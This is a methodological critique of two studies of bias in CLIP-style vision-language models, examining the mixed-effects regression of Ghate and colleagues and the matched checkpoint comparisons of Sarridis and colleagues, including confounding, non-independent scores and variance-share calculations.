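A mixed-effects regression combines fixed effects, which are the same in every group of tests, with random effects, which can differ from group to group. Ghate and colleagues fitted this one:

$$\begin{aligned}d_{ij}={}&\beta_0+\beta_1\log(\text{param})_{ij}+\beta_2\,\text{arch}_{ij}+\beta_3\,\text{dataset}_{ij}+\beta_4\log(\text{datasize})_{ij}\\&+u_{0j}+u_{1j}\log(\text{param})_{ij}+u_{2j}\log(\text{datasize})_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}\end{aligned}$$

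Here $d_{ij}$ is the association score number $i$ in group of tests $j$.

- $\beta_0$ is the expected score for a checkpoint of average size with the reference architecture and the reference dataset.
- $\beta_1$ and $\beta_4$ are the effects of parameter count and data size. Ghate and colleagues rescaled both logarithms to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so $\beta_1$ is the change in $d$ when the log parameter count rises by one standard deviation.
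- $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ each stand for a set of coefficients, one for every family of architectures or datasets except the reference. The reference dataset is CC12M. The coefficient for LAION is therefore the expected difference in $d$ between a LAION checkpoint and a CC12M checkpoint that match on everything else in the equation.
- $u_{0j}$ gives each group of tests its own baseline. The flower-insect tests average 1.34 and the race tests 0.25, and without this term the regression would treat that gap as noise.
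- $u_{1j}$ and $u_{2j}$ let the effects of parameter count and data size differ between groups of tests. Datasets and architectures have no such terms, so the equation assumes that replacing LAION with DFN moves the score by the same amount in every test.
- $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains.

Ghate and colleagues counted an effect as significant if $p<0.01$. The last column of the table comes from subtracting the LAION coefficient from the others.

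| | Coefficient (against CC12M) | Standard error | $p$ | Against LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFN | 0.608 | 0.116 | <0.001 | +0.275 |
| CommonPool | 0.399 | 0.106 | <0.001 | +0.066 |
| Merged2B | 0.396 | 0.128 | 0.002 | +0.063 |
| WebLI | 0.387 | 0.122 | 0.001 | +0.054 |
| DataComp | 0.360 | 0.108 | 0.001 | +0.027 |
| OpenAI's private set | 0.351 | 0.097 | <0.001 | +0.018 |
| LAION | 0.333 | 0.106 | 0.002 | 0 |
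| MetaCLIP | 0.314 | 0.111 | 0.005 | −0.019 |
| YFCC15M | 0.233 | 0.106 | 0.028 | −0.100 |
| CC12M | 0 | – | – | −0.333 |
| Log data size | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.037 | – |
| Log parameters | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.589 | – |

The seven architecture families in the equation scored between 0.062 and 0.158 above the reference architecture. NLLB-CLIP, whose text encoder comes from a translation system, had the smallest $p$-value, 0.041. Ghate and colleagues base their conclusion about the importance of the training set on these figures.

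The last column makes that conclusion look much weaker. The estimates for the seven large web collections from MetaCLIP to CommonPool lie within 0.085 of one another, while those for the architecture families, including the reference, span 0.158. Without DFN and the two small datasets, the estimated differences between datasets are no larger than those between architectures, and sampling error could produce either set of differences.

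The choice of reference determines which differences get a $p$-value, but it does not affect the scores that the regression predicts. Ghate and colleagues chose CC12M because they expected it to have the lowest bias, and comparing the other dataset families with the lowest one makes many differences look significant. A joint test of whether all ten families have the same average would give the same result with any reference, but they do not report one.

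DFN stands apart from the rest, with a gap of 0.275 from LAION. The published table does not give the standard error of that gap. If the errors of the two coefficients were independent, the standard error would be 0.157 and the gap would not be significant. But both coefficients contain the same error from CC12M, so the true standard error is probably smaller and the gap may well be significant.

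### The model behind the reference

The CC12M reference appears to come from one trained network. OpenCLIP's list of checkpoints has two entries for CC12M, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 with a slightly different activation function, but both use the same weights file. An older list in ITRA's *Load Pretrained Multi-modal Weights* also has CC12M only under ResNet-50. Ghate and colleagues also used models from OpenAI and from Cherti and colleagues, but none of those were trained on CC12M.

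Anything peculiar to this network shifts all nine dataset coefficients together. The residual variance is 0.195, so the average of 26 scores from one model has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.195/26}=0.087$. This accounts for most of the OpenAI coefficient's standard error of 0.097. The calculation treats the scores as independent, although they come from a single run with a single random seed.

It is unknown how much a CLIP-style model's average $d$ varies between seeds. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the standard error for LAION would rise from 0.106 to at least $\sqrt{0.106^2+0.1^2}=0.146$, and its coefficient of 0.333 would no longer be significant at the 0.01 level ($p=0.02$). The coefficient for DFN, which has four checkpoints on OpenCLIP's list, would still be significant.

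Eight of the 18 tests about people represent the groups by names, but the makers of CC12M replaced names in its captions with a placeholder. A model trained on captions with hardly any names has had little chance to learn that some names are more pleasant than others, so it may score low on these tests whatever it has learned about faces. Ghate and colleagues suggest that the replacement may have lowered bias, but leave the question to later work. A simple check would be to refit the regression without the name tests. If the gap between CC12M and the other datasets shrank, part of CC12M's apparent advantage would come from how the tests represent people.

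### Counting the same model 26 times

The dependence between scores affects every coefficient because the equation has a random effect for the group of tests but none for the checkpoint. All 26 scores from a checkpoint share its dataset, architecture and seed. If something outside the equation raises many of them together, the regression counts that one influence up to 26 times, and the standard errors come out too small.

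If the parts of a checkpoint's scores that the regression doesn't explain have an average correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the variance of a dataset coefficient grows by a factor of about $1+25\rho$. At $\rho=0.05$ the factor is 2.25, so standard errors rise by half. The $z$-value for LAION (the coefficient divided by its standard error) then falls from 3.1 to 2.1, below the 2.58 needed for $p<0.01$, while the $z$-value for DFN falls from 5.2 to 3.5 and stays above that threshold. The actual correlation is unknown, and it could be close to zero if whatever raises one kind of association lowers another.

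Adding a random intercept $v_m$ for each checkpoint $m$ would let the regression estimate this shared variation. Resampling whole checkpoints, each with all its scores, would also give valid standard errors. Neither fix requires training a new model, and Ghate and colleagues announce a public release of their code and data.

The 131 checkpoints probably do not come from 131 separate runs, but even a random intercept would treat them as if they did. OpenCLIP's list includes several LAION-400M models twice, with weights saved after 31 and after 32 passes through the data. Ghate and colleagues removed OpenCLIP entries whose scores were identical to those of a model from Cherti and colleagues, but that filter would miss these pairs because the extra pass would change the scores slightly. Resampling should therefore keep all the checkpoints from one run together.

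### Factors that change together

A regression can separate two confounded factors only if some checkpoints have one without the other. The table shows which combinations of dataset and image encoder are on OpenCLIP's list. That list overlaps with the set of models in the study but isn't identical to it. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional design than ResNet, and EVA is a group of Vision Transformers that start from separately pre-trained weights.

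| Dataset family | ResNet | ConvNeXt | Standard ViT | EVA | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC12M | yes | – | – | – | – |
| YFCC15M | yes | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI's private set | yes | – | yes | – | – |
| LAION | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
| CommonPool and DataComp | – | – | yes | – | – |
| MetaCLIP | – | – | yes | – | – |
| DFN | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Merged2B | – | – | – | yes | – |
| WebLI | – | – | – | – | yes |

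The confounding is clearest in the bottom row, where every WebLI checkpoint is a SigLIP model. SigLIP has a different training objective from CLIP, so the WebLI coefficient of 0.387 measures the combined effect of the data and the objective. Adding more SigLIP checkpoints trained on WebLI would not separate the two.

The models trained on CC12M and YFCC15M are all ResNets. To compare them with the DFN models, which are all Vision Transformers, the regression has to estimate the effect of architecture separately. OpenAI's dataset is the only one with models of both types, so this estimate depends on OpenAI's nine models. It also assumes that changing the encoder would have the same effect on models trained on CC12M as on models trained on OpenAI's data.

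The estimates for convolutional models are imprecise because the regression includes so few of them. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between ResNets and the reference architecture runs from −0.071 to 0.215. An effect of 0.2 could easily have gone undetected, even though it would be more than twice the spread among the large web collections.

Ghate and colleagues first tried to give each of the 26 datasets and 55 architectures its own coefficient. That required 79 coefficients for 131 checkpoints, and the fit did not converge. They then merged the datasets into ten families and the architectures into eight. This made the regression stable but grouped very different training sets together. The LAION family, for example, includes LAION-Aesthetics, a subset chosen for attractive pictures.

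CommonPool is the most mixed family, with some models trained on unfiltered pairs and others on pairs that passed various filters, so its coefficient of 0.399 doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. The filtered DataComp sets have a slightly lower coefficient of 0.360, and the reference set, CC12M, is also filtered. Apart from DFN, then, these results give little support to the paper's claim that filtering is associated with more bias.

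The CommonPool models on OpenCLIP's list also come in four scales:

| Scale | Samples seen | Batch size | Image encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 13 million | about 4,000 | ViT-B/32 |
| Medium | 128 million | about 4,000 | ViT-B/32 |
| Large | 1 billion | about 8,000 | ViT-B/16 |
| Extra large | 13 billion | about 90,000 | ViT-L/14 |

The pool of available pairs also grows from one scale to the next. The equation includes data size and parameter count but leaves out samples seen, batch size and tokenizer. If longer training raises association scores, the regression will attribute part of that increase to data size, because training length and data size rise together here.

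The same problem affects comparisons between families. Suppose each tenfold increase in samples seen raised $d$ by 0.1, and the models trained on dataset A had seen 100 times as many samples as those trained on dataset B. Leaving out training length would then add 0.2 to A's coefficient relative to B's, even if the two datasets contained the same stereotypes. CC12M's coefficient is especially likely to be distorted in this way, because the CC12M network almost certainly saw far fewer samples than the 13 billion that many of the larger models saw. Reaching that number would take more than 1,000 passes over CC12M's 12 million pairs.

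### Flowers, insects and the sign of a score

The two baseline comparisons, flowers with insects and instruments with weapons, account for eight of the 26 tests and 1,048 of the 3,406 scores. A model that recognizes weapons and flowers well should associate flowers with pleasantness more strongly than insects, and instruments more strongly than weapons.

Ghate and colleagues correlated scores on these tests with the models' general quality, measured by performance on VTAB+, a collection of 35 image classification and retrieval tasks. Better models scored higher on the tests about objects. Depending on the version of the test, the correlation was 0.44 to 0.69 for flowers and insects and 0.71 to 0.82 for instruments and weapons. In the tests about people, race scores rose with performance in the image-only version ($r=0.35$), gender scores fell in two versions ($r=-0.51$ and $-0.27$), and most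 of the other correlations were not significant.

A dataset that produces better models can therefore get a higher "bias" coefficient without changing how models treat people. DFN is the most likely example, since its filter was designed to raise accuracy. But quality is unlikely to explain the whole DFN effect. Even if DFN models scored a full standard deviation (about 0.42) higher on the eight baseline tests and no higher on the other 18, their average over all 26 tests would rise by only 0.13, about half of the gap between DFN and LAION. Repeating the regression without the baseline tests would show how much of the effect comes from them.

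The sign of $d$ also makes the regression harder to interpret. A negative score reverses the human stereotype, so a rise from −0.8 to 0 counts as more bias, although the model has stopped favouring either group. About 21 per cent of the scores were zero or negative. The age tests averaged 0.007, with a standard deviation of 0.743, because image tests tended to favour old people and text tests young people. A positive coefficient therefore means that scores move towards the human stereotype, not necessarily that the gap between groups widens. Fitting the absolute value of $d$, separately for race, gender and age, would show what predicts the size of the gap.

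### Why a coefficient is not a share of variance

The share of the variation in bias that the data explains depends on how many models of each kind exist, as well as on the coefficients. CC12M's coefficient is about 0.35 below that of a typical checkpoint, but if CC12M has only one checkpoint out of 131, it adds only about $0.35^2/131=0.001$ to the variance of $d$. By the same calculation, the dataset coefficients have a variance of roughly 0.005 if CC12M has one checkpoint, YFCC15M two and DFN four, as on OpenCLIP's list, and the rest are spread over the large web collections. For data size and parameter count, the variance of the average effect is the square of the coefficient, because Ghate and colleagues standardized both variables. The remaining figures come from their regression output.

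| Source of variation in $d$ | Variance |
|---|---|
| Baseline differences between groups of tests | 0.463 |
| Dataset family, average effect | about 0.005 |
| Data size, average effect | 0.004 |
| Data size, differences in its effect between groups of tests | 0.015 |
| Parameter count, average effect | 0.0001 |
| Parameter count, differences in its effect between groups of tests | 0.004 |
| Residual | 0.195 |

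By this estimate, the average effect of the dataset family accounts for less than 1 per cent of the total. Most of the total comes from differences between tests, such as those on flowers and on race, which have nothing to do with the models. If those differences are left out, the dataset family accounts for about 2 per cent of the remainder.

Parameter count has almost no effect on average, but its effect varies between groups of tests about as much as average scores vary between dataset families. The standard deviation of its slope is $\sqrt{0.004}=0.063$, so larger models probably score higher in some groups and lower in others. The slope for data size has an average of 0.062 and a standard deviation of 0.12, which implies a negative slope in roughly three groups out of ten. These variances are uncertain. The variance of the data-size slope, for example, is 0.015 with a standard error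 of 0.012.

The regression can understate the dataset's influence because its equation assumes that each dataset has the same effect in every test. If DFN raised race scores and lowered age scores, its average effect would be small and the rest would end up in the residual. The table therefore can't establish whether the dataset or the model matters more.

### Computing a share

For a mixed-effects regression, statisticians distinguish a marginal $R^2$, the share of variance that the fixed effects explain, from a conditional $R^2$, which adds the random effects. Random slopes complicate the calculation because their contribution depends on the value of the predictor. For an intercept variance $\sigma_0^2$, a slope variance $\sigma_1^2$ and a covariance $\sigma_{01}$, a score with predictor value $x$ has a random-effect variance of

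$$\sigma_0^2+2x\sigma_{01}+x^2\sigma_1^2$$

Johnson (2014), in *Extension of Nakagawa & Schielzeth's R2GLMM to random slopes models*, solves this by averaging the expression over all observations. With standardized predictors, the average of $x$ is 0 and the average of $x^2$ is 1, so the middle term drops out. For Ghate and colleagues, this leaves $0.463+0.004+0.015=0.482$. If we ignore architecture and the correlations between factors, the marginal $R^2$ is about 1 per cent and the conditional $R^2$ about 72 per cent.

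Some bias studies report how much of the variance different factors explain. *StylisticBias* (2026) examined how changes to a person's appearance affect the judgements of six models that accept images and text. The kind of change and the trait being judged together explained 59 per cent of the variance, and differences between individual faces explained another 5 per cent.

To find the share that belongs to one factor, an investigator can compare nested models, where one regression contains all the factors of the other and one more. Stoffel, Nakagawa and Schielzeth (2021), in *partR2*, describe the procedure for mixed-effects regressions. The investigator fits the full equation, removes the dataset family, fits it again with the same random effects and divides the loss of explained variance by the total:

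$$R^2_{\text{dataset}}=\frac{V_{\text{full}}-V_{\text{without dataset}}}{V_{\text{total}}}$$

$V_{\text{full}}$ and $V_{\text{without dataset}}$ are the variances that the fixed effects explain in the two fits. The result counts only the variance that the dataset explains and the other factors cannot. When two factors are correlated, the variance they explain jointly counts toward neither, so both can look unimportant even if together they explain a great deal. Repeating the calculation on data simulated from the fitted equation gives a confidence interval.

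The alternative is to add the factors one at a time and record how much each one adds to the explained variance, but the amount credited to each factor then depends on the order. In an invented example with two standardized factors, a property of the data has an effect of 0.3, training length has an effect of 0.1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Together they explain a variance of $0.3^2+0.1^2+2(0.3)(0.1)(0.8)=0.148$.

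| | Data property | Training length |
|---|---|---|
| Data property enters first | 0.144 (98%) | 0.004 (2%) |
| Training length enters first | 0.032 (22%) | 0.116 (78%) |
| Average of the two orders | 0.088 (60%) | 0.060 (40%) |

The data property's share of the explained variance is 98 per cent or 22 per cent, depending only on the order in which the factors enter the regression. *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (Grömping, 2007) examines averaging each factor's share over all possible orders. This average is equivalent to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The shares are never negative and always add up to the total explained variance. All the coefficients for a dataset family have to enter together as one block. The four factors of Ghate and colleagues can enter in 24 orders, which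 need only 16 regressions. Adding samples seen, batch size and tokenizer raises the number of orders to 5,040, but the number of regressions to only 128.

The averaged shares still depend on which factors are correlated. In the example, training length would receive 32 per cent of the explained variance even if it had no effect, because it is correlated with the data property. Grömping also examines a weighted average that always gives such a factor zero, but argues that zero is not always right. One factor may work entirely through another. For example, a developer with a larger collection of pairs may decide to train for longer, and the longer training may change the bias. Data size would then be a real cause even if it had no effect once training length was fixed. The checkpoints can fit this explanation and one in which data size has no effect equally well, so the investigator has to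 decide which is plausible from knowledge of how developers train models.

No method can divide the WebLI coefficient between the data and the SigLIP objective as long as every checkpoint trained on WebLI also uses that objective. Separating the two requires checkpoints that differ in only one factor, such as the matched groups that Sarridis and colleagues compare.

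## Matched pairs that differ in one factor

A regression uses an equation to adjust for all the factors that differ between models. An investigator who distrusts the equation can use matching instead, which means searching the released checkpoints for pairs that agree in everything recorded about them except one factor. The estimated effect is the average difference within the pairs:

$$\hat{\delta}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(y'_k-y_k\right)$$

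For encoder size, $y_k$ is the score of the smaller model in pair $k$ and $y'_k$ the score of the larger one.

Comparing models trained on the same dataset avoids mistaking an effect of the data for an effect of model size. Suppose every model trained on an old dataset scores 60 and every model trained on a new one scores 80, whatever its size. Developers train three small models and one large model on the old data, and one small model and three large models on the new data. The small models average 65 and the large ones 75, so size appears to add ten points. But small and large models trained on the same dataset have the same score, so the matched comparison correctly shows that size has no effect.

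Most checkpoints have no partner that differs in only one factor, so matching discards much of the data. It also doesn't control for differences that nobody recorded or that the investigator didn't match on.

Sarridis and colleagues provide the largest set of matched comparisons. They tested 194 checkpoints, nearly all of OpenCLIP's library. The checkpoints have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and were trained on 24 datasets. Some share a training run, but the researchers treated them all as independent, so the study's *p*-values are somewhat too small.

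### Hair colour and cars

Sarridis and colleagues measured accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the subgroup a model does worst on) on CelebA and UrbanCars. In CelebA, the model decides whether a person is blond, and gender is the misleading cue. The captions for blond people describe their hair as "blonde", "light blonde", "golden" or "platinum blonde", and the captions for everyone else use words such as "black", "auburn" and "grey".

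The misleading cues in UrbanCars are the background and a second object. The dataset involves no social group, so only CelebA is directly relevant to bias about people. The UrbanCars captions use words for kinds of car ("sedan", "pickup") rather than "urban" and "country", which could also describe the background.

### How matching changes the picture

The table shows the correlations across all 194 checkpoints (Spearman's $\rho$, which compares rankings) alongside the matched differences (in percentage points).

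| | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, correlation | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Larger encoder, 26 matched comparisons | +2.63 | −0.56 | −4.22 |
| Data size, correlation | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Patch width, correlation | −0.60 | −0.38 | −0.22 |
| Patch width 16 to 32, 7 matched comparisons | −3.8 | +1.6 | −6.8 |
| Image resolution, correlation | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Higher resolution, 25 matched comparisons | +1.73 | −0.33 | +3.39 |

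The correlation on CelebA suggests that larger models rely less on gender, but the difference between matched pairs has the opposite sign. This is probably because many of the small models in OpenCLIP's library come from early or deliberately small training runs. For example, the models trained on CommonPool's smallest set average 3.8 per cent on ImageNet and 44.4 per cent on CelebA. Their small training set, 13 million pairs, explains these poor scores better than their small encoders do.

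On this evidence, a larger encoder makes little or no difference to gender bias on CelebA, so the reversal doesn't show that larger encoders make it worse. Of the 26 differences, 10 are positive and 16 are negative, and the average is close to zero. Comparing only the smallest and largest model in each matched series gives an average difference of −0.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −2.5 to +1.2.

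Patch width is the second factor for which the difference on CelebA reverses in the matched comparisons, and the matched difference is again small. On ImageNet, models with smaller patches are more accurate either way, but the gap falls from 34.4 points across all checkpoints (14-pixel patches against 32) to 3.8 points in the matched comparisons (16 against 32). The patch widths compared differ slightly, but most of the raw gap must come from other factors, since models with smaller patches also tend to be newer, larger and trained on better data.

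Sarridis and colleagues consider data size the most reliable factor because its correlation falls least from one test to the next. They also compared datasets in seven matched groups, but show the results only as a plot and report no average effect. The correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars has the same weakness as the others, because it includes models that were trained on 13 to 128 million image-text pairs and recognize very little.

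### Eleven series, 26 differences

The 26 comparisons of encoder size come from only 11 series of models. The models in each series share the same family, dataset, resolution and patch width. The table gives their UrbanCars scores, from the smallest encoder to the largest. CLIPA is a way of training CLIP with less compute, and MetaCLIP2 is a later version of MetaCLIP with broader coverage.

| Family, dataset and resolution | Worst-group accuracy (%) | First to last |
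|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B, 224 | 72.8, 48.8, 70.0, 78.4 | +5.6 |
| CLIP, CommonCrawl-2.5B, 224 | 48.0, 26.8, 55.6 | +7.6 |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B, 224 | 52.8, 79.2, 58.4 | +5.6 |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B, 336 | 58.4, 78.4, 58.4 | 0.0 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP2, 224 | 46.1, 52.0 | +5.9 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP2, 378 | 76.8, 31.2 | −45.6 |
| SigLIP, WebLI, 256 | 61.6, 36.8 | −24.8 |
| SigLIP, WebLI, 384 | 67.2, 56.8 | −10.4 |
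| SigLIP2, WebLI, 256 | 82.4, 34.4, 50.4 | −32.0 |
| SigLIP2, WebLI, 384 | 78.4, 38.4, 73.6 | −4.8 |
| SigLIP2, WebLI, 512 | 77.6, 52.0 | −25.6 |

Sarridis and colleagues compared every pair within a series, so the differences overlap. In a series with scores $a$, $b$ and $c$, the three differences add up to $(b-a)+(c-a)+(c-b)=2(c-a)$. The middle score cancels out, so the jump to 79.2 in the middle of the first CLIPA series does not affect the average of −4.22. The change from first to last counts twice, which gives a series of three models twice the weight of a series of two.

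Counting each series once, from first to last, gives an average change of −10.8. If the 11 series were independent, the 95 per cent interval would run from about −23 to +2, so even this larger drop could be due to chance. Several series are also closely related. Developers often make a high-resolution model by training a low-resolution one a little further, and the SigLIP2 base models have the same CelebA score, 86.7, at all three resolutions in the matched series.

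The drop depends heavily on one source of data. The differences average −14.9 in the five WebLI series and +1.5 across the 17 differences from the other series. The WebLI series are also the only ones that include a base-size encoder, because in other families the base encoders have patches of 16 or 32 pixels and the large encoders have patches of 14. All five steps from base to large in the WebLI series lower the score, by 30 points on average. The other six series begin with a large or huge encoder, so they can't show whether the step from base to large would have the same effect on other data.

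The scores also rise and fall sharply within a series. Nearly all the UrbanCars scores in the paper are multiples of 0.4, which suggests about 250 photographs in each group. With groups of that size and an accuracy of 60 per cent, each score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/250}$, or 3.1 points, so two models could differ by up to 9 points through the choice of photographs alone. The LAION-2B series falls by 24 points and then rises by 21, which the choice of photographs cannot explain. A smooth effect of size could not produce that pattern either.

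Part of the difference may be seed noise. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) found in *Demystifying CLIP Data* that the ImageNet accuracy of a ViT-B/32 varied by only about 0.1 points between seeds, so the 2.63-point gain on ImageNet is well above the noise. Sarridis and colleagues don't report how much worst-group accuracy varies between seeds.

The wording of the captions also affects the results. If a model gives "truck", "jeep" and "pickup" slightly higher similarity scores with every picture, its accuracy falls in all the groups of city cars, and so does the lowest of the eight group accuracies. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the bias tests with ImageNet's 80 caption templates, the correlation between the number of parameters and UrbanCars scores rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which meets their criterion for significance at the 0.01 level in a sample of 194. The correlation for data size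 rose from 0.41 to 0.49.

They suggest that larger models are better at using context, which helps when the background and the object fit the car and misleads when they don't. The correlation between parameters and accuracy is 0.52 on pictures where both cues fit, 0.49 where only the background conflicts, 0.25 where only the object conflicts and 0.16 where both do. Larger models gain less on pictures with conflicting cues, but the correlations are all positive, so they give no sign that larger models do worse on those pictures.

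ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a model that does well on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83.0 and 85.0 per cent score 31.2, 73.6 and 86.4 on UrbanCars. Only six of the 194 checkpoints are among the best 20 on both CelebA and UrbanCars. The six include the largest encoder in the LAION-2B series but also a base-size SigLIP2 model.

### Patch size and resolution

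The matched loss of 6.8 points on UrbanCars from wider patches is an average of very different results:

| Training set | CelebA, 16 to 32 | UrbanCars, 16 to 32 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private set | +3.6 | −21.6 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | +0.5 | −16.8 |
| LAION-400M | +4.5 | −14.4 |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | +7.0 | −1.6 |
| LAION-2B | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| WebLI | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| DataComp-1B | −3.4 | +9.2 |

The loss is more than 14 points on all three sets of 400 million pairs, but less than 2 points on the three sets with at least 2 billion. A plausible explanation is that a model with coarse patches needs more examples to tell a car from its surroundings. Sarridis and colleagues don't mention this pattern, and six comparisons are too few to establish it, but with losses this uneven, the average of −6.8 is a poor predictor for any particular dataset. On CelebA, where the face and hair fill most of the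 picture, coarse patches do no clear harm.

The DataComp-1B row is the exception, but its two models differ in more than patch size. According to OpenCLIP, the ViT-B/32 was trained on 34 billion samples at a resolution of 256 pixels, and the ViT-B/16 on 13 billion at 224. The ViT-B/32 thus had more than twice as many training samples, and it is the only one of the seven that scores higher on ImageNet than its ViT-B/16 counterpart. Without this row, the average loss on UrbanCars grows from 6.8 to 9.5 points.

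The results for resolution are just as uneven. Going from 256 to 384 pixels adds 9.8 points on UrbanCars on average, but going from 224 to 384 adds nothing. Among the MetaCLIP2 models, going from 224 to 378 raises the huge encoder's score from 46.1 to 76.8 but lowers the largest encoder's from 52.0 to 31.2. The average gain across the 25 comparisons is 3.39 points, which is small compared with these changes. The comparisons also overlap, like the size comparisons, since a step from 256 to 512 repeats the steps from 256 to 384 and from 384 to 512.

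### Differences the match left out

Sarridis and colleagues did not match the models on samples seen or batch size. Cherti and colleagues found that seeing more samples itself improves accuracy. In the LAION-2B series, the large and huge encoders saw about 34 billion samples, but *Large Scale OpenCLIP*, the announcement of these models, gives only 12 billion for the next size up, ViT-g/14. According to its name, the largest checkpoint saw 39 billion samples in batches of 160,000 pairs, about twice the batch size of the large and huge encoders. These differences don't explain the drop from 72.8 to 48.8, which comes between the two models with the most similar training, but they do affect the later steps in the series.

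Some entries in the matched tables appear to average several checkpoints. For SigLIP2 with a patch width of 16, the patch-size comparison uses an UrbanCars score of 80.4. This is exactly the average for the four base models listed elsewhere in the paper, which score 83.2 at the default resolution and 82.4, 78.4 and 77.6 at 256, 384 and 512 pixels. The comparison with a patch width of 32 therefore mixes resolutions.

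The biggest loss in the resolution comparisons, 8.0 points on UrbanCars and 5.8 on CelebA, occurs at the step from 224 to 240 pixels. OpenCLIP's 240-pixel model is a variant of ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M, with wider layers in both encoders. The ordinary ViT-B/16 had a fault in the shuffling of its training data for most of its run. If these are the two models compared, the widths of both encoders and the data shuffling changed along with the resolution.

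No match is possible when a model family and a dataset always occur together, as PE (Perception Encoder) and MetaCLIP-5.4B do. Every PE model trained on that dataset and no other model did, so the two have identical rows in the paper's two rankings: 74.1 per cent on ImageNet, 72.3 on CelebA and 70.2 on UrbanCars, with the same standard deviations. Nobody can tell from these checkpoints whether the encoder or the data produced the scores. The amount of training could also have affected them, since OpenCLIP's *open clip torch* reports that the largest PE model saw 86 billion samples, nearly seven times as many as the original CLIP models.

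### The 25 points credited to curation

The study's most striking claim about data comes from comparing models that were not matched. Models trained on DFNDR-2B average 78.7 per cent on UrbanCars, and models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B average 54.1 per cent. The datasets are similar in size, and Sarridis and colleagues call the first curated and the second unfiltered. They conclude that the 25-point gap is "attributable to curation alone".

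CommonCrawl-2.5B was almost certainly filtered, so the comparison is between two methods of curation. OpenCLIP labels MetaCLIP's 2.5-billion-pair checkpoints "metaclip_fullcc", short for full Common Crawl, according to the MetaCLIP instructions reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. The encoders in the study's CommonCrawl rows, from ViT-B/32 to the largest, are the ones Xu and colleagues trained on those 2.5 billion pairs. To build the set, Xu and colleagues kept English captions, removed duplicates and explicit material, and required each caption to contain at least one of 500,000 terms, which left 10.7 billion pairs. They then limited how many pairs each common term could contribute, which reduced the set to 2.5 billion.

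DFNDR-2B differs from it in more than curation. Apple's researchers made DFNDR-2B for MobileCLIP2, a family of small models meant to run on phones. They started from DFN-2B and added captions written by another model, along with the vectors that two already trained CLIP-style models, the teachers, assign to each image and caption (Faghri, Vasu and colleagues, 2025, *MobileCLIP2*). The new model learns from a weighted average of the ordinary contrastive loss and a distillation loss, which is small when it and the teachers give each image-caption combination in a batch similar probabilities. The new model can therefore learn the teachers' associations between images and words, including any about people.

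This method has a large effect on accuracy. In a smaller experiment, Faghri and colleagues trained the same encoder on 12 million pairs. Replacing DataComp's pairs with DFN's raised ImageNet accuracy from 44.6 to 49.9 per cent, and then adding the synthetic captions and the distillation loss raised it to 63.0 per cent. They didn't measure worst-group accuracy, but a method that adds 13 points on ImageNet could well change scores on UrbanCars too.

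The study's own ranking supports this. DFN-2B, which has the same filtered pairs as DFNDR-2B without the additions, averages 62.8 on UrbanCars, 8.7 points above CommonCrawl-2.5B and 15.9 below DFNDR-2B. Most of the 25 points therefore separate two versions of one filtered dataset, and they coincide with the synthetic captions, the distillation and MobileCLIP2's architecture. Even the remaining 8.7 points are uncertain, because the models trained on each dataset use different encoders and their scores have standard deviations of 10.8 and 18.7. DFN's good result also doesn't carry over to other measures, since Ghate and colleagues found the highest association scores in models trained on DFN data.

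Some of the checkpoints that Sarridis and colleagues tested may also have run with the wrong formula for transforming signals inside the network. Xu and colleagues trained their models with a formula called QuickGELU, and OpenCLIP warns that accuracy drops when such weights are run with the standard one. Sarridis and colleagues report ImageNet accuracies for the CommonCrawl-2.5B models that are 1.0 to 1.7 points below those that Xu and colleagues published. The shortfall is 1.9 points for OpenAI's two base models, which also use QuickGELU. LAION-2B's large, huge and largest encoders don't use it, and their accuracies are within 0.1 points of the published ones. The wrong formula would produce this pattern, but its effect on worst-group accuracy is unknown.

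### The same encoder on different data

The paper's tables contain better comparisons of datasets. The patch-size results include each base encoder's score for each training set, so the reader can compare datasets using the same encoder.

| Training set | CelebA, ViT-B/32 | CelebA, ViT-B/16 | UrbanCars, ViT-B/32 | UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 81.9 | 77.4 | 52.0 | 66.4 |
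| OpenAI's private set | 75.8 | 72.2 | 29.6 | 51.2 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 70.8 | 70.3 | 54.4 | 71.2 |
| LAION-2B | 80.3 | 81.1 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 76.4 | 69.4 | 69.2 | 70.8 |

The top three rows are unusually well matched. Each dataset has about 400 million pairs, and each model processed about 13 billion samples in training. OpenCLIP's LAION-400M models used batches of about 33,000 pairs, as did OpenAI's and MetaCLIP's. On CelebA, LAION-400M comes first and MetaCLIP-400M last with both encoders, 11.1 points apart for ViT-B/32 and 7.1 for ViT-B/16. Within any one of these datasets, changing the patch width moves the CelebA score by less than 5 points. On UrbanCars, MetaCLIP-400M comes first and OpenAI's dataset last, by 20 points or more.

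MetaCLIP also allows a close comparison of data size, because Xu and colleagues curated both of their sets the same way and trained on 12.8 billion samples from each. Going from 400 million to 2.5 billion pairs raises ViT-B/32's score by 14.8 points on UrbanCars and 5.6 on CelebA, but lowers ViT-B/16's by 0.4 and 0.9. The LAION sets give similar results on UrbanCars, with gains of 14.0 points for ViT-B/32 and 0.8 for ViT-B/16, although the models trained on the larger set also trained for longer. On UrbanCars, more data helped ViT-B/32, which uses coarser patches, to resist the background, but barely changed ViT-B/16.

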